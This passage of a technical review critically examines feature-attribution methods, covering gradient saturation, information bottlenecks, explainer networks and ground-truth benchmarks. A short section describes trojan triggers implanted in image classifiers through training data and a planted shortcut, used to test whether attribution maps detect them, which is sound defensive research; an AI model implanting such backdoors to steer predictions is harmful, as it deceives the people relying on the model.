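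Experiments by Caraker and colleagues support this distinction. They trained 50 boosted-tree models on breast-cancer data with different random seeds and compared how the models ranked features by importance. Worst perimeter and worst area, which have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, were ranked in a different order in 48 per cent of pairs of models. Mean area and mean concave points are also highly correlated, at 0.82, but differ more in importance, and their order differed in only 2 per cent of pairs. In simulations with a correlation of 0.5, the rate of disagreement fell from 50 per cent when the features had equal effects to zero when the effects differed by 0.2. For a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference in effects, the paper reports a rate of 48 per cent in one table and zero in another.

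Caraker and colleagues also claim that the Rashomon property is inevitable for correlated features under any random training procedure that treats them symmetrically. Their argument assumes that two such features almost never get the same score, and they call their justification for this informal. The assumption also conflicts with their own model of boosting, in which two features from a correlated group of five tie 60 per cent of the time. The property may well still hold in that model, because each feature sometimes scores higher than the other.

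They checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The formalisation has 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms. The central theorem uses none of the axioms and assumes only the Rashomon property. The check guarantees that the conclusion follows from this property, but not that the models a bank might train have it.

Other results depend on axioms about how boosted trees divide credit between correlated features. At a correlation of 0.9, the axioms imply that the favoured feature appears in 5.3 times as many splits as another feature in its group, but the measured ratios range from 1.3 to 2.5 depending on tree depth. This poor fit limits how well the results apply to real models, even if the proofs are correct.

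One of these secondary results does depend on d. If two models favour different features within a correlated group of m, the correlation between their complete rankings is at most 1 − 3m²/(d³ − d). For m = 5 and d = 20, this bound is 0.99, and it gets closer to 1 as d grows. Two rankings can therefore look almost identical overall even if the order within a group is arbitrary.

### One model or all good models

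The two impossibility results apply to different questions. In the work of Bilodeau and colleagues, the user wants to know how one fixed model behaves, and more queries to that model can provide the answer. Caraker and colleagues ask for a ranking that holds for every model in a class, which more queries to one model can't provide because the rankings differ between models. Caraker and colleagues describe the earlier theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both properties, and the theorem is about what such scores fail to reveal.

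Caraker and colleagues argue that the reason a lender gives for refusing a loan can be a coin flip, because retraining with a new seed may swap the ranking of income and the debt ratio. But the lender used one particular model to refuse the applicant. If that model relied on income, income is the correct reason, even if another equally accurate model would have relied on the debt ratio. Averaging over both models could give the applicant a reason that played no part in the refusal. By contrast, a medical researcher who wants to know whether tumour perimeter or area is more informative shouldn't rely on one model's ranking, because another equally accurate model may rank them differently.

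For questions about all good models, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting a tie when the difference is too small to be reliable. The order of worst perimeter and worst area still changed 30 per cent of the time with averages of 25 models. They report that it never changed with averages of 50, but this is probably because they had only 50 models, so every average was the same. Reducing the rate to 5 per cent for this pair would take about 120 models, according to their formula.

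### Recourse against robustness

Someone whose application was rejected may want an explanation that shows what to change. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call an attribution method recourse sensitive if, whenever the user can reach a good enough result within a set distance, the attribution points in a direction that leads to one. They call the method robust if its attributions change continuously with the input, so that similar users get similar advice. They prove that for some continuous models no attribution method can have both properties.

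Take f(x) = x², and suppose each user can change x by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Users below −0.25 can succeed only by lowering x, so their score must be negative. Users above 0.25 can succeed only by raising x, so their score must be positive. Users in between can do either. A continuous score must be zero somewhere in between, where a user gets no direction even though either would work.

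This example has one feature. For more features, the proof uses a similar function along a line through the input space, so the result doesn't depend on d.

Fokkema and colleagues also illustrate the problem using the example of a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If the two are equally bright, making the background either lighter or darker would help. But for one such picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods each gave all the pixels the same score, and changing every pixel equally leaves the contrast unchanged.

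One solution is to change the form of the explanation. A list of all the directions that would work doesn't have to switch abruptly from one to another, and the website could tell the user to increase the contrast. Another solution is to restrict the model. If the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set, each user has a single nearest accepted input. The direction towards it provides recourse and changes continuously. Without such a restriction, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse, since the main purpose of an explanation is to help the user.

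### Explanations shorter than the model

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) considers explanations that are simpler functions, rather than lists of scores for one input. Such a function, g, stands in for the model f on every input. Its complexity, K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

The main theorem is that if g is simpler than f by more than a constant, the two differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, which is impossible because it is shorter than the shortest program for f. This argument does not depend on d.

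It also reveals little about how good a short explanation can be. Suppose a model adds a million random digits to a simple formula, all beyond the third decimal place of its outputs. The model is very complex, but the formula alone predicts every output to within 0.001. Rao also derives a minimum error, but that minimum is zero for a model whose output can take any value in a range. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) calls a similar bound for systems with random outputs the "most naive" one, and explains that it can't show a clear relationship between an explanation's length and its accuracy.

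A second result, for functions with a limited slope, depends on the number of features, d. Rao approximates such a function by dividing the input space into cubes and storing one value for each. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the slope is at most 1 and the allowed error is 0.1, this takes 64 cubes for two features and about a trillion for ten. Rao concludes that the necessary complexity grows exponentially with d. But the construction shows only that exponential complexity is sufficient, and the paper's lower bound grows only in proportion to d.

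The hardest functions need explanations whose length grows exponentially with the number of features, d, which can be proved by counting. If the space is divided into 4ᵈ cubes and a function has either a peak or a dip of height 0.125 in each cube, there are 2 to the power 4ᵈ possible functions. No explanation can be within 0.1 of two different ones, so some need an explanation of at least 4ᵈ bits, or about a million bits for ten features.

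This exponential growth arises because the explanation has to cover the whole input space. Rao also shows that an explanation for a limited region can be much simpler. For example, a ReLU network is linear in a small region around almost every input, so d slopes and one constant describe it exactly there, however complex it is elsewhere.

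## Limits when gradients and activations are available

An analyst who can run a network backwards gets the slope of its output with respect to all d input features from a single call. The forward pass multiplies each layer's activations by a weight matrix, and the backward pass multiplies by its transpose, which takes about as many operations. A gradient therefore takes about as much computation as two queries at any resolution, plus the memory to store the activations. Estimating the same slopes from outputs alone, by changing one pixel at a time, would take 50,177 queries for a photograph of 50,176 pixels.

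Access to gradients and activations removes the shortage of information behind the query bounds. There are 2ᵈ possible supports, so the support entropy never exceeds d bits, while a gradient consists of d numbers of perhaps 32 bits each. A gradient is therefore always large enough to encode the correct support, although it may not do so.

For a linear model, one gradient call returns every weight wᵢ, and with it every feature's exact contribution, without assuming sparsity. Adding up the contributions of the pixels in a segment gives the segment's exact contribution, so the same call works for every resolution. For a ReLU network, the gradient is exact within the small region around the input where the network is linear, but removing a single feature may move the input out of that region.

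### Saturated decisions

Suppose 100 pixels of a photograph show a dog's face, each with brightness 1, and the model outputs min(1, s/10), where s is their total brightness. Ten of these pixels would be enough for the full output. With all 100 present, the gradient is zero for each of them and for the 50,076 pixels the model ignores, so it can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

In a real network, the slopes in such a region are usually small and irregular rather than exactly zero. Software often scales each heatmap by its largest value, which can make these small slopes look like strong evidence.

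A final sigmoid, which turns a score into a probability p, causes milder saturation. It multiplies every slope by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999. The ranking of the pixels doesn't change, and the analyst can avoid the problem by differentiating the score instead of the probability. This doesn't help with the dog's face, because there the score itself levels off.

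Integrated Gradients does find the face. Along the path from a black image, the output rises only during the first tenth, and each of the 100 pixels gets a score of 0.01. However, with 200 steps, 180 fall where the output is flat. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) observed a similar pattern over 100 ImageNet photographs, where on average the output was flat at first, then changed rapidly and levelled off. The gradients in the flat parts add noise to the final scores.

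### Why gradient maps are noisy at high resolution

Before training, the weights into a unit with d inputs usually have a variance proportional to 1/d, which keeps the unit's output at a reasonable size. The slope for each pixel is then about 1/√d, so the sum of the absolute slopes grows in proportion to √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved in 2019 that this growth occurs at initialisation for many standard architectures, and it persisted after training in their experiments.

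This growth matters for attribution because most of the contributions cancel. If each input value is +1 or −1 and the slopes are random, the contributions typically sum to about 1 in magnitude, while their absolute values sum to about 0.8√d, which is 26 for a 32 by 32 image and 179 for a 224 by 224 image. Training makes the slopes less random, so it may weaken the cancellation.

Depth makes gradients change erratically between inputs, an effect known as shattering. In a random ReLU network, about half the units in a layer are active for any given input. If two inputs activate independent halves, only a quarter of the units are active for both. With weights scaled to preserve the size of the gradient, each layer halves the correlation between the gradients for the two inputs. After 16 layers, the correlation is about 0.000015. With skip connections, which add a block's input to its output,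 the correlation falls by only a quarter per block and is about 0.01 after 16 blocks. The correlation is higher than these figures for two nearly identical images, because they activate mostly the same units. Myana and colleagues cite shattering as one cause of unstable attributions but do not measure it.

Layers that skip positions add a regular grid pattern to the gradient. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels alternately once and twice. In two dimensions, each pixel is therefore covered one, two or four times, and with random weights the typical gradient sizes have the ratio 1 : 1.4 : 2. The first filter of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, is seven pixels wide and also moves two at a time, which reduces the largest ratio to 1.33. Max pooling has a stronger effect, because a 2 by 2 window passes the gradient to only one of its four positions.

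### What smoothing removes

Blurring a map with a Gaussian of standard deviation 2 pixels reduces independent pixel noise about sevenfold and almost completely removes a two-pixel grid. A large relevant region keeps its height, so it stands out from the noise seven times more clearly. The peak of a one-pixel line falls to 20 per cent of its original height, so the line stands out only 1.4 times more clearly. The peak of a single relevant pixel falls to 4 per cent, which makes the pixel 3.5 times harder to see against the noise.

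A frequency filter involves the same trade-off. If it removes every horizontal or vertical pattern that repeats more often than once every eight pixels, it keeps 6.5 per cent of the frequency components in a 224 by 224 map. This reduces independent noise about fourfold, but the map can no longer show detail narrower than about four pixels.

With fifty noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad reduces independent errors sevenfold without mixing the scores of neighbouring pixels. But the result describes the model's average slope around the input, so it can miss an effect that depends on exact pixel values. SmoothGrad also doesn't solve saturation. In the dog example, noise of 10 per cent changes the total brightness by about 1, far too little to lower it from 100 to the threshold of 10.

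Myana and colleagues compared several methods on six current networks. Their own method, ERIG, follows the same path as Integrated Gradients. At each step it divides the change in output among the features, with weights proportional to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is a feature's slope and τ is 3. Here are some of the results for one convolutional network and one transformer:

| Network and method | Noise score (higher is cleaner) | Relative instability | Overlap with object | Insertion score |
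|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101, Integrated Gradients | 6.6 | 30.3 | 0.078 | 0.395 |
| ResNet101, SmoothGrad | 10.1 | 102.3 | 0.129 | 0.183 |
| ResNet101, ERIG | 16.8 | 1.1 | 0.162 | 0.489 |
| ViT-Base, Integrated Gradients | 7.2 | 20.6 | 0.054 | 0.535 |
| ViT-Base, SmoothGrad | 9.3 | 12.5 | 0.115 | 0.367 |
| ViT-Base, ERIG | 19.3 | 4.9 | 0.120 | 0.693 |

The noise score is minus the base-10 logarithm of the estimated noise variance. On ResNet101, SmoothGrad's score corresponds to a noise variance about 3,500 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients. But multiplying every value in a map by 0.1 raises the noise score by 2 without changing the pattern. Stability also depends on scale. On ResNet101, ERIG's scores change about 8,000 times less than those of Integrated Gradients in absolute terms, but only 28 times less in relative terms.

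ERIG's formula also gives some credit to features that the network doesn't use, since exp(0) is 1. At τ = 3, a pixel with a slope of 0.1 gets only 0.3 per cent more credit than an unused pixel. Nearly equal scores are bound to be stable, so the insertion score, which depends only on the ranking, is better evidence than stability that ERIG finds relevant pixels.

On all six networks, SmoothGrad's maps overlapped more with the object than Integrated Gradients' maps did, but had worse insertion scores. We would expect this if smoothing makes maps look better but loses detail the model uses. But the comparison doesn't isolate smoothing, because Integrated Gradients also multiplies by xᵢ − bᵢ and averages along a path.

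### Adding noise to activations

Instead of measuring slopes, an analyst can measure how much noise the network's activations tolerate. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, do this with an information bottleneck, a stage that limits how much information passes through it:

1. Choose a layer and estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation over many images.
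2. Replace each activation R with Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes.
3. Start with λ = 0.993 everywhere and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise L_CE + βL_I. Here L_CE is the classification loss, L_I measures the information that passes, and β sets the trade-off between them.
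4. Add up the information over all channels at each location and enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image.

The search takes ten steps with ten noisy copies each. To measure the information, Schulz and colleagues compare the distribution of Z for a given activation with a fixed Gaussian that has mean μ and standard deviation σ. If r = (R − μ)/σ, the difference in bits is

[ ½( (1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1 ) − ln(1 − λ) ] / ln 2.

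For r = 1, this is 0 bits at λ = 0, 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5 and 3.2 bits at λ = 0.9. Its average over images equals the mutual information between R and Z plus a nonnegative term, so the average is an upper bound on the mutual information. A heatmap uses the value for one image, so its scores are not strictly bounds on mutual information.

A score of exactly zero still means that every λ at that location is 0, so the later layers received only noise from there. If the network makes the same prediction anyway, the prediction didn't require information from that location. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network may still use that information when no noise is added. If a photograph shows two dogs, for example, the method may keep one and replace the other with noise, although the network normally uses both.

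Scores near zero guarantee much less. A tree that covers 20,000 pixels at 0.001 bits each could supply up to 20 bits, and identifying one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes only 10.

The guarantee is also limited to activations and does not cover the pixels beneath them. In the ResNet-50 layer that Schulz and colleagues use, neighbouring locations are 8 pixels apart and each can depend on an area of 91 by 91 pixels. Information from a pixel beneath a location that scores zero may therefore reach the output through a neighbouring location. Deeper layers have fewer locations and give blurrier maps. At an early layer, the search overfits to the grid created by strides and pooling, so the method blurs λ during the search.

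On ResNet-50, 62 per cent of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the box around the labelled object, compared with 47 per cent for the best competing method. The maps therefore locate objects well, but a network may also rely on the background.

### Bottlenecks at pixel level

Moving the bottleneck closer to the input means the map needs less enlarging, but it makes the Gaussian assumption less accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that this inaccuracy leads to overestimating the information in early layers, so the search removes too much. In their VGG-16 example, the relevant object, a broom, fades from the map as the bottleneck moves towards the first layer.

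Zhang and colleagues start with a bottleneck in a deep layer. They then train a generative model to find a pixel mask, λ_G, that produces a distribution of activations in that layer similar to the bottleneck's. Finally, they fit a second pixel mask, Λ, as the explanation, using λ_G as a prior. The method gives one score per input value and also works for text models, where the activations have no spatial layout to enlarge.

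The prior changes what a pixel's score in bits means. Where λ_G = 1, the formula gives zero information for any value of Λ, and the search can let those pixels through without an information penalty. So a score of zero bits no longer means that the network can do without the pixel. The mask Λ is easier to interpret, because Λ = 0 still means that only noise passed. But the mask also depends on the earlier search in the deep layer, where locations in VGG-16 are 8 pixels apart. It may therefore not be accurate to the pixel, even though it gives each pixel a score.

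Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, avoid the Gaussian assumption about pixels. A network chooses a signal-to-noise ratio γᵢ for each pixel value, with a penalty that favours more noise, while the classifier must still recognise the noisy image. A second network, a denoiser like those in image generators, then estimates how well the original can be recovered. The score is

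Aᵢ = ½ ∫₀^γᵢ mmse(γ)ᵢ dγ,

where mmse is the smallest achievable mean squared error in recovering that pixel. For an independent Gaussian pixel with variance 1, mmse is 1/(1 + γ), and the score in bits is ½ log₂(1 + γᵢ), the same expression as for a noisy query.

Pixels in real images depend on one another, which may explain some of the method's sharp outlines. A denoiser can predict a patch of clear sky from its surroundings but makes larger errors along an edge. The formula would therefore highlight edges even if every pixel had the same γ and the classifier relied on all pixels equally. Comparing the map of γ with the final map would show how much of the detail comes from the denoiser.

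The published calculation also integrates over log γ from zero, so it starts at γ = 1 instead of γ = 0. A Gaussian pixel with a score of zero could therefore still carry half a bit of information, and noisier pixels get negative scores.

| Bottleneck | Spacing of scores | What may limit the actual detail |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map (Schulz and colleagues) | 8 pixels in ResNet-50 | Each location depends on up to 91 by 91 pixels |
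| Input (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 pixel | The prior comes from a deep layer |
| Diffusion model (Chen and colleagues) | 1 pixel | The denoiser's errors follow edges in the image |

Chen and colleagues report that their method needs less than 3 per cent of pixel values to reach the required confidence, while the other methods need at least 13 per cent. The test restores the highest-scoring values to an image of pure noise. Because this test closely resembles the method's own training objective, the result is weak evidence that the fine detail is correct.

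### Explainer networks

An explainer network is trained once and then outputs an attribution map in one pass. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explainer with a frozen image encoder, DINOv3, followed by trained layers that enlarge the encoder's features to full resolution. The explainer's only inputs are the image and the class to explain.

During training, the method divides the explainer's map into a grid of cells between 8 and 32 pixels wide and averages the scores in each cell. It removes or restores cells in order of their average score, then runs the classifier on the results. The loss is lower when the class probability falls quickly as the top cells are removed and rises quickly as they are restored. Ordinary sorting has no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation. Training takes about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors,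 after which each map takes 0.016 seconds.

The maps follow object outlines in much finer detail than 8 pixels, although the classifier never responds to changes that small during training. Randomly shifting the grid helps the explainer learn where boundaries usually lie, but it doesn't measure where they lie in a new photograph. The finest detail therefore probably comes from DINOv3's features and the enlarging layers, which act as a prior about where objects end. Schinagl and colleagues don't test this directly.

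Some of their results fit this explanation. An explainer trained only with 32-pixel cells scored 0.671 on insertion minus deletion, not far below the 0.715 of the standard version. The score fell by only 6 to 9 per cent when an explainer was used on a related classifier it wasn't trained for. This could mean that the classifiers rely on the same evidence, or that much of the map has little to do with either classifier. The finer maps also overlapped slightly less with object masks (0.667) than maps from a slower method that ranks whole patches (0.702).

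Schinagl and colleagues planted a shortcut in a classifier by fine-tuning it on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses appeared with a small white circle. Its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100 per cent. An explainer trained on the original classifier still highlighted the usual features instead of the circle. It couldn't detect the change because it doesn't use the classifier when it produces a map. If two classifiers predict the same class for an image, the explainer gives them the same map, however differently they reach the decision.

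The remedy is to update the explainer on the particular image, using gradients from the classifier being explained. The map shifted towards the circle over one to five of these updates. Three updates also improved the average scores on ordinary photographs and took about half a second per image.

### Output decoders that discard directions

A gradient can also be misleading if the analyst differentiates the wrong output. For example, a network that predicts where a person is looking outputs a vector, but a decoder keeps only its direction, so doubling the vector doesn't change the prediction. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) show in *Attribution Through the Decoder* that attributing the raw coordinates can credit inputs that affect only the vector's length.

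One example is a model that computes f(a, b) = eᵇ(sin a, cos a) and predicts the angle of this output. The angle is a, and b changes only the length. Analysts commonly explain the sum of the two coordinates. At a = 45° and b = 0, the slope of the sum is 0 for a and 1.41 for b, so this explanation gives all the credit to b, which has no effect on the prediction. Differentiating the angle itself gives the correct slopes, 1 for a and 0 for b.

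For an output decoder that divides the raw vector z by its length, the correction multiplies the network's derivatives by

(I − ppᵀ)/‖z‖, where p = z/‖z‖.

The correction removes any change along z and keeps the changes that rotate z. For Integrated Gradients, the analyst has to apply it at every step. If the analyst applies it only at the end of the path from (0, 0) to (π/2, 1), b still gets a score of −2.56.

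Bin Zaqy and Bent tested the effect on synthetic images in which one half determined the direction and the other only the length. A separate branch of the network processed each half. The baseline applied a version of Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by their gradients, to the raw coordinates. It put 50 per cent of its attribution on the irrelevant half when the output was an angle in a plane, and 72 per cent when the output was a direction in space. The corrected version put less than 0.1 per cent there.

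The separate branches made the problem unusually severe. When a single network processed both halves, the difference between corrected and uncorrected Grad-CAM almost disappeared. In a controlled series of 35 networks, letting the length branch also use features from the relevant half reduced the gap from 0.63 to 0.40. The failure therefore depends on how the network represents length and direction, so the 72 per cent figure shouldn't be taken as typical.

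On real photographs, removing the highest-scoring 10 per cent of pixels moved the predicted gaze by 6.5° with the corrected map and 4.5° with the uncorrected one. The sum of coordinates responds to only one of the directions in which the gaze can turn, while the corrected version covers them all. Output length was not the problem, because this network already normalised its output.

An experiment on object rotation separates the two effects. The prediction moved by 63.0° on average with the full correction and 48.9° with the raw sum. With a single number computed from the decoded rotation, which ignores everything the output decoder discards, it moved by 49.2°, about the same as with the raw sum. Ignoring the discarded directions was therefore not enough, because a single number still can't capture many of the ways an object can turn.

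The gains were less consistent elsewhere. In predicting the time of day from plant photographs, corrected Grad-CAM did better on two networks and worse on two, with only one trained copy of each. For gaze, in a test on one trained network, covering image patches one at a time moved the prediction further than corrected Grad-CAM at every level of removal. The patch method needed 169 forward passes per image but no gradients.

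## Testing attributions against known answers

We can't check an attribution for an ordinary photograph, because nobody knows which pixels the network used. Researchers therefore create cases with a known answer, or ground truth. Some plant an informative feature in the training data, some set the model's weights by hand, and others ask people to outline the object in each picture.

Tests of attribution methods differ in what the researcher knows for certain. A researcher who plants a feature in the data knows that it carries information about the label, but a network trained on the data may ignore it. A researcher who sets the model's weights by hand knows how it computes every output. An outline of a dog in a picture shows where the dog is, but the model may have classified the picture by the dog's lead.

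### Shapes planted in noise

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) plants tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, in 64-by-64-pixel images. In the simplest version, a model has to tell a T near the top left from an L near the bottom right. In the hardest versions, the shape moves and rotates, or both shapes appear in every image and the class depends on whether both are bright, both are dark, or one is bright and the other dark. The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph.

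They generated 40,000 images for each version, trained three kinds of model to at least 80 per cent accuracy, and ran 16 attribution methods. For comparison, they scored four maps that don't depend on the model: two edge filters, random numbers and the image itself. One score was the share of total attribution that fell on the planted shapes.

No method was best throughout. On smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness, beat nearly all the attribution methods when the shapes moved or when both appeared together. The filter can find the shapes without any model because a smoothed background has almost no sharp edges. A good score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a method reflects the model, though the comparison doesn't prove that the attributions were uninformative. Clark and colleagues warn that the moving shapes had to be very conspicuous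 before the networks could learn the task.

The models may not have used everything that the benchmark counts as relevant. In the simplest version, an empty top-left corner is as informative as an L at the bottom right, so the ground truth includes both places. But a model could rely on the top left alone. For that model, a map that highlighted only that corner would be correct, and it would get the maximum score for the share of attribution on the shapes. Its precision, the share of its k highest-scoring pixels that belong to the true set of k, would be little more than half.

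### Watermarks and what the model learned

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, checked whether the model used the planted feature, a translucent watermark. They made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the confounded set, 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs had the watermark. In the balanced set, half of each did, and the third set had no watermarks.

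The models trained on confounded data had learned the shortcut. They scored a random dog above a random cat with probability 0.92 on confounded test images but only 0.79 on balanced ones.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues then divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. For all five attribution methods, this ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever data set the model was trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, while whether the model had learned from confounded or balanced data explained only 2 to 3 per cent.

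The result undermines the common inference that a model has learned a watermark as a shortcut if a heatmap highlights it. Clark and colleagues go further and argue that the attributions mostly reflect conspicuous image structure, largely independent of the model. This claim is harder to support, because the watermark changed the outputs even of models trained without it. Those models scored 0.90 on clean images, 0.87 when half the images carried a watermark and 0.85 on the confounded set, so an attribution to the watermark may be correct. A better test would add the watermark to each image and compare the change in each model's output with the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct queries of this kind.

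In another experiment, they inverted the brightness encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, and trained new models. Gradient SHAP and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation now assigned the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three training sets. They take this as evidence that the methods follow raw pixel values. For Integrated Gradients with the usual baseline of zero, a simpler explanation is that the baseline changed color. Zero means black in the ordinary encoding and white in the inverted one, and a pale watermark is far from black but close to white. The two maps should therefore differ, because they measure importance relative to different colors.

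### Trojans and the blank image

A trojan is a rule that someone implants in a network through its training data, so that a trigger such as a small patch produces a chosen label. Researchers can add and remove the trigger to confirm that the model uses it. This makes the ground truth firmer than it is for a feature that merely predicts the label, although the network may use only part of the trigger.

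In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods from Captum, a software library, on a network with trojans. They measured the average absolute difference between each attribution map (with values from −1 to 1) and a mask that is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but all except occlusion nearly always did worse than a blank map of zeros. Occlusion, a method from 2013, slides a grey patch over the image and records how far the output falls.

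A blank map can have a lower error than a map that ranks the trigger perfectly. If the trigger covers 2 per cent of the picture, the blank map's error is 0.02. A map that gives every trigger pixel a 1 and every other pixel 0.03 ranks all the trigger pixels above the rest, but its error is 0.029. That map would score about 20 on the ratio from the watermark study, where 1 is chance. A map that gives one trigger pixel a 1 and every other pixel 0 beats the blank map, though it shows almost nothing of the trigger's extent. The comparison with a blank map is good evidence that the maps contain a lot of stray attribution, but weaker evidence that a person couldn't use them to find a trojan.

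Resolution also matters here because the blank map becomes harder to beat as the number of features, d, grows. If only five features matter, its error is 0.1 at 50 features and 0.005 at 1,000. Planted causes can be easy to find at low resolution, as ContextCite's results with planted instructions suggest.

### Models with known weights

*XAI-Units* (2025) provides small networks with an adjustable number of features and derives the correct attribution scores from their formulas. The weights are set by hand, so researchers don't need to check whether the model learned to use a feature. However, a hand-built network may not behave like a trained one.

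Even complete knowledge of a model's weights doesn't always determine the right attribution scores. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give different scores even for a function as simple as the minimum of two features, so a benchmark that uses either method's scores as the correct answers will count the other's as wrong by definition. *XAI-Units* calculates its answers relative to a baseline, so they also depend on which baseline is chosen. When features affect the output only in combination, as in the examples behind the error bounds of You and colleagues, there may be no correct set of individual scores.

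*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* instead defines true importance by intervening on the input and measuring the effect on the prediction. True importance then reflects how the model behaves, but many attribution methods calculate much the same thing, so a benchmark built this way may favour them.

Known weights are most useful where all reasonable definitions of credit agree. For instance, a feature with no effect on the output should get no credit. The Astronaut model, which sums the pixels in a rectangle, can be used to test this, as can the two-branch networks of Bin Zaqy and Bent, in which half of the image couldn't affect the predicted direction.

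### Outlines drawn by people

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with pixel-level outlines of the object. The first test was the Pointing Game, which counts a success if the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three of the networks.

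However, the boxes covered 59 per cent of the average picture, so choosing a pixel at random succeeds about six times in ten. A map that always peaks near the centre will do better still, regardless of the model.

For the gradient and Grad-CAM families, Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, which covers 18 per cent of the picture on average. Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fell to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. They conclude that none of the methods locates objects well at this level of detail. Still, a map that puts 60 per cent of its attribution on 18 per cent of the picture gives the average object pixel about seven times as much as the average background pixel. At Grad-CAM's worst score, 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2, the object pixel gets less than twice as much.

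A score of 1 would not necessarily mean that the attribution is correct either. If a network recognises ducks partly by the water around them, an accurate map has to put some credit outside the duck. A low score can therefore mean that the attribution is wrong or that the model relies on the background, and we can't tell which from the outline alone.

The choice of network also affected which method did best. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by their Pointing Game scores on each network and correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.35, and the correlation between a standard convolutional network and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) also reports that no method does best under all conditions on tabular data. A good result on one model is therefore limited evidence that the same method will work on another.

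### Should a noise-cancelling feature count?

Tests with planted features are harder to interpret when the best model uses a feature that is unrelated to the label. In the standard example, from Haufe and colleagues (2014), the label z is 1 or −1. One sensor records x₁ = z + η, where η is noise, and another records only the noise, x₂ = η. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the label perfectly. The feature x₂ is a suppressor variable because it is unrelated to the label but lets the model cancel the noise in x₁.

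Suppose z = −1 and η = 3, so the input is (2, 3) and the output is −1. These are the scores from several methods:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley value, baseline zero | 2 | −3 |
| Covariance of the feature with the output | 1 | 0 |

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a more general version in which the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear model then has weights in the ratio

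w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂.

With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's. Wilming and colleagues show that LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and several other methods give the suppressor some credit. Their formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared inputs, which can't be right for a linear model. The correct score, w₂(x₂ − b₂), also credits the suppressor unless x₂ equals its baseline. Like the covariance, the methods that give the suppressor zero credit use the statistics of the training data.

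The argument against highlighting x₂ starts from the expectation that a highlighted feature is related to the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically dependent on the target. If the target is a disease, a doctor who sees x₂ highlighted may think it is a symptom, but a researcher who then looked for a link between x₂ and the disease would find none.

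However, the model does use x₂. Setting it to zero in the example changes the output from −1 to 2, which reverses the decision. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, x₁ alone gives the right label 69 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for both features together. Anyone who wants to know whether a faulty second sensor could change the diagnosis needs to see x₂ in the explanation.

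The definition based on dependence also has trouble with one of the *XAI-TRIS* tasks, in which the class depends on whether two shapes match in brightness. Each shape is equally likely to be bright or dark in both classes, so against white noise, a single pixel of either shape is as unrelated to the label as x₂ is. Clark and colleagues still count these pixels as relevant, by also accepting features that are related to the target by construction. This is sensible, since no model could solve the task without using some of these pixels. But x₂ is like them in that it becomes informative once we know another feature, x₁. A definition that considers features together, rather than one at a time, will therefore generally include x₂ as well as the pixels.

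The feature x₂ contributed to the decision but is not related to the disease, so whether it belongs in the answer depends on which of the two someone is asking about. An explanation could avoid the confusion by reporting how the model uses a feature separately from how the feature relates to the target.

Smoothing the noise in *XAI-TRIS* creates suppressors, because the noise next to a shape becomes correlated with the noise underneath it, and a model can use the first to cancel the second. Most methods scored lower on these backgrounds, but some of the attributions counted as errors may correctly identify features the model used.

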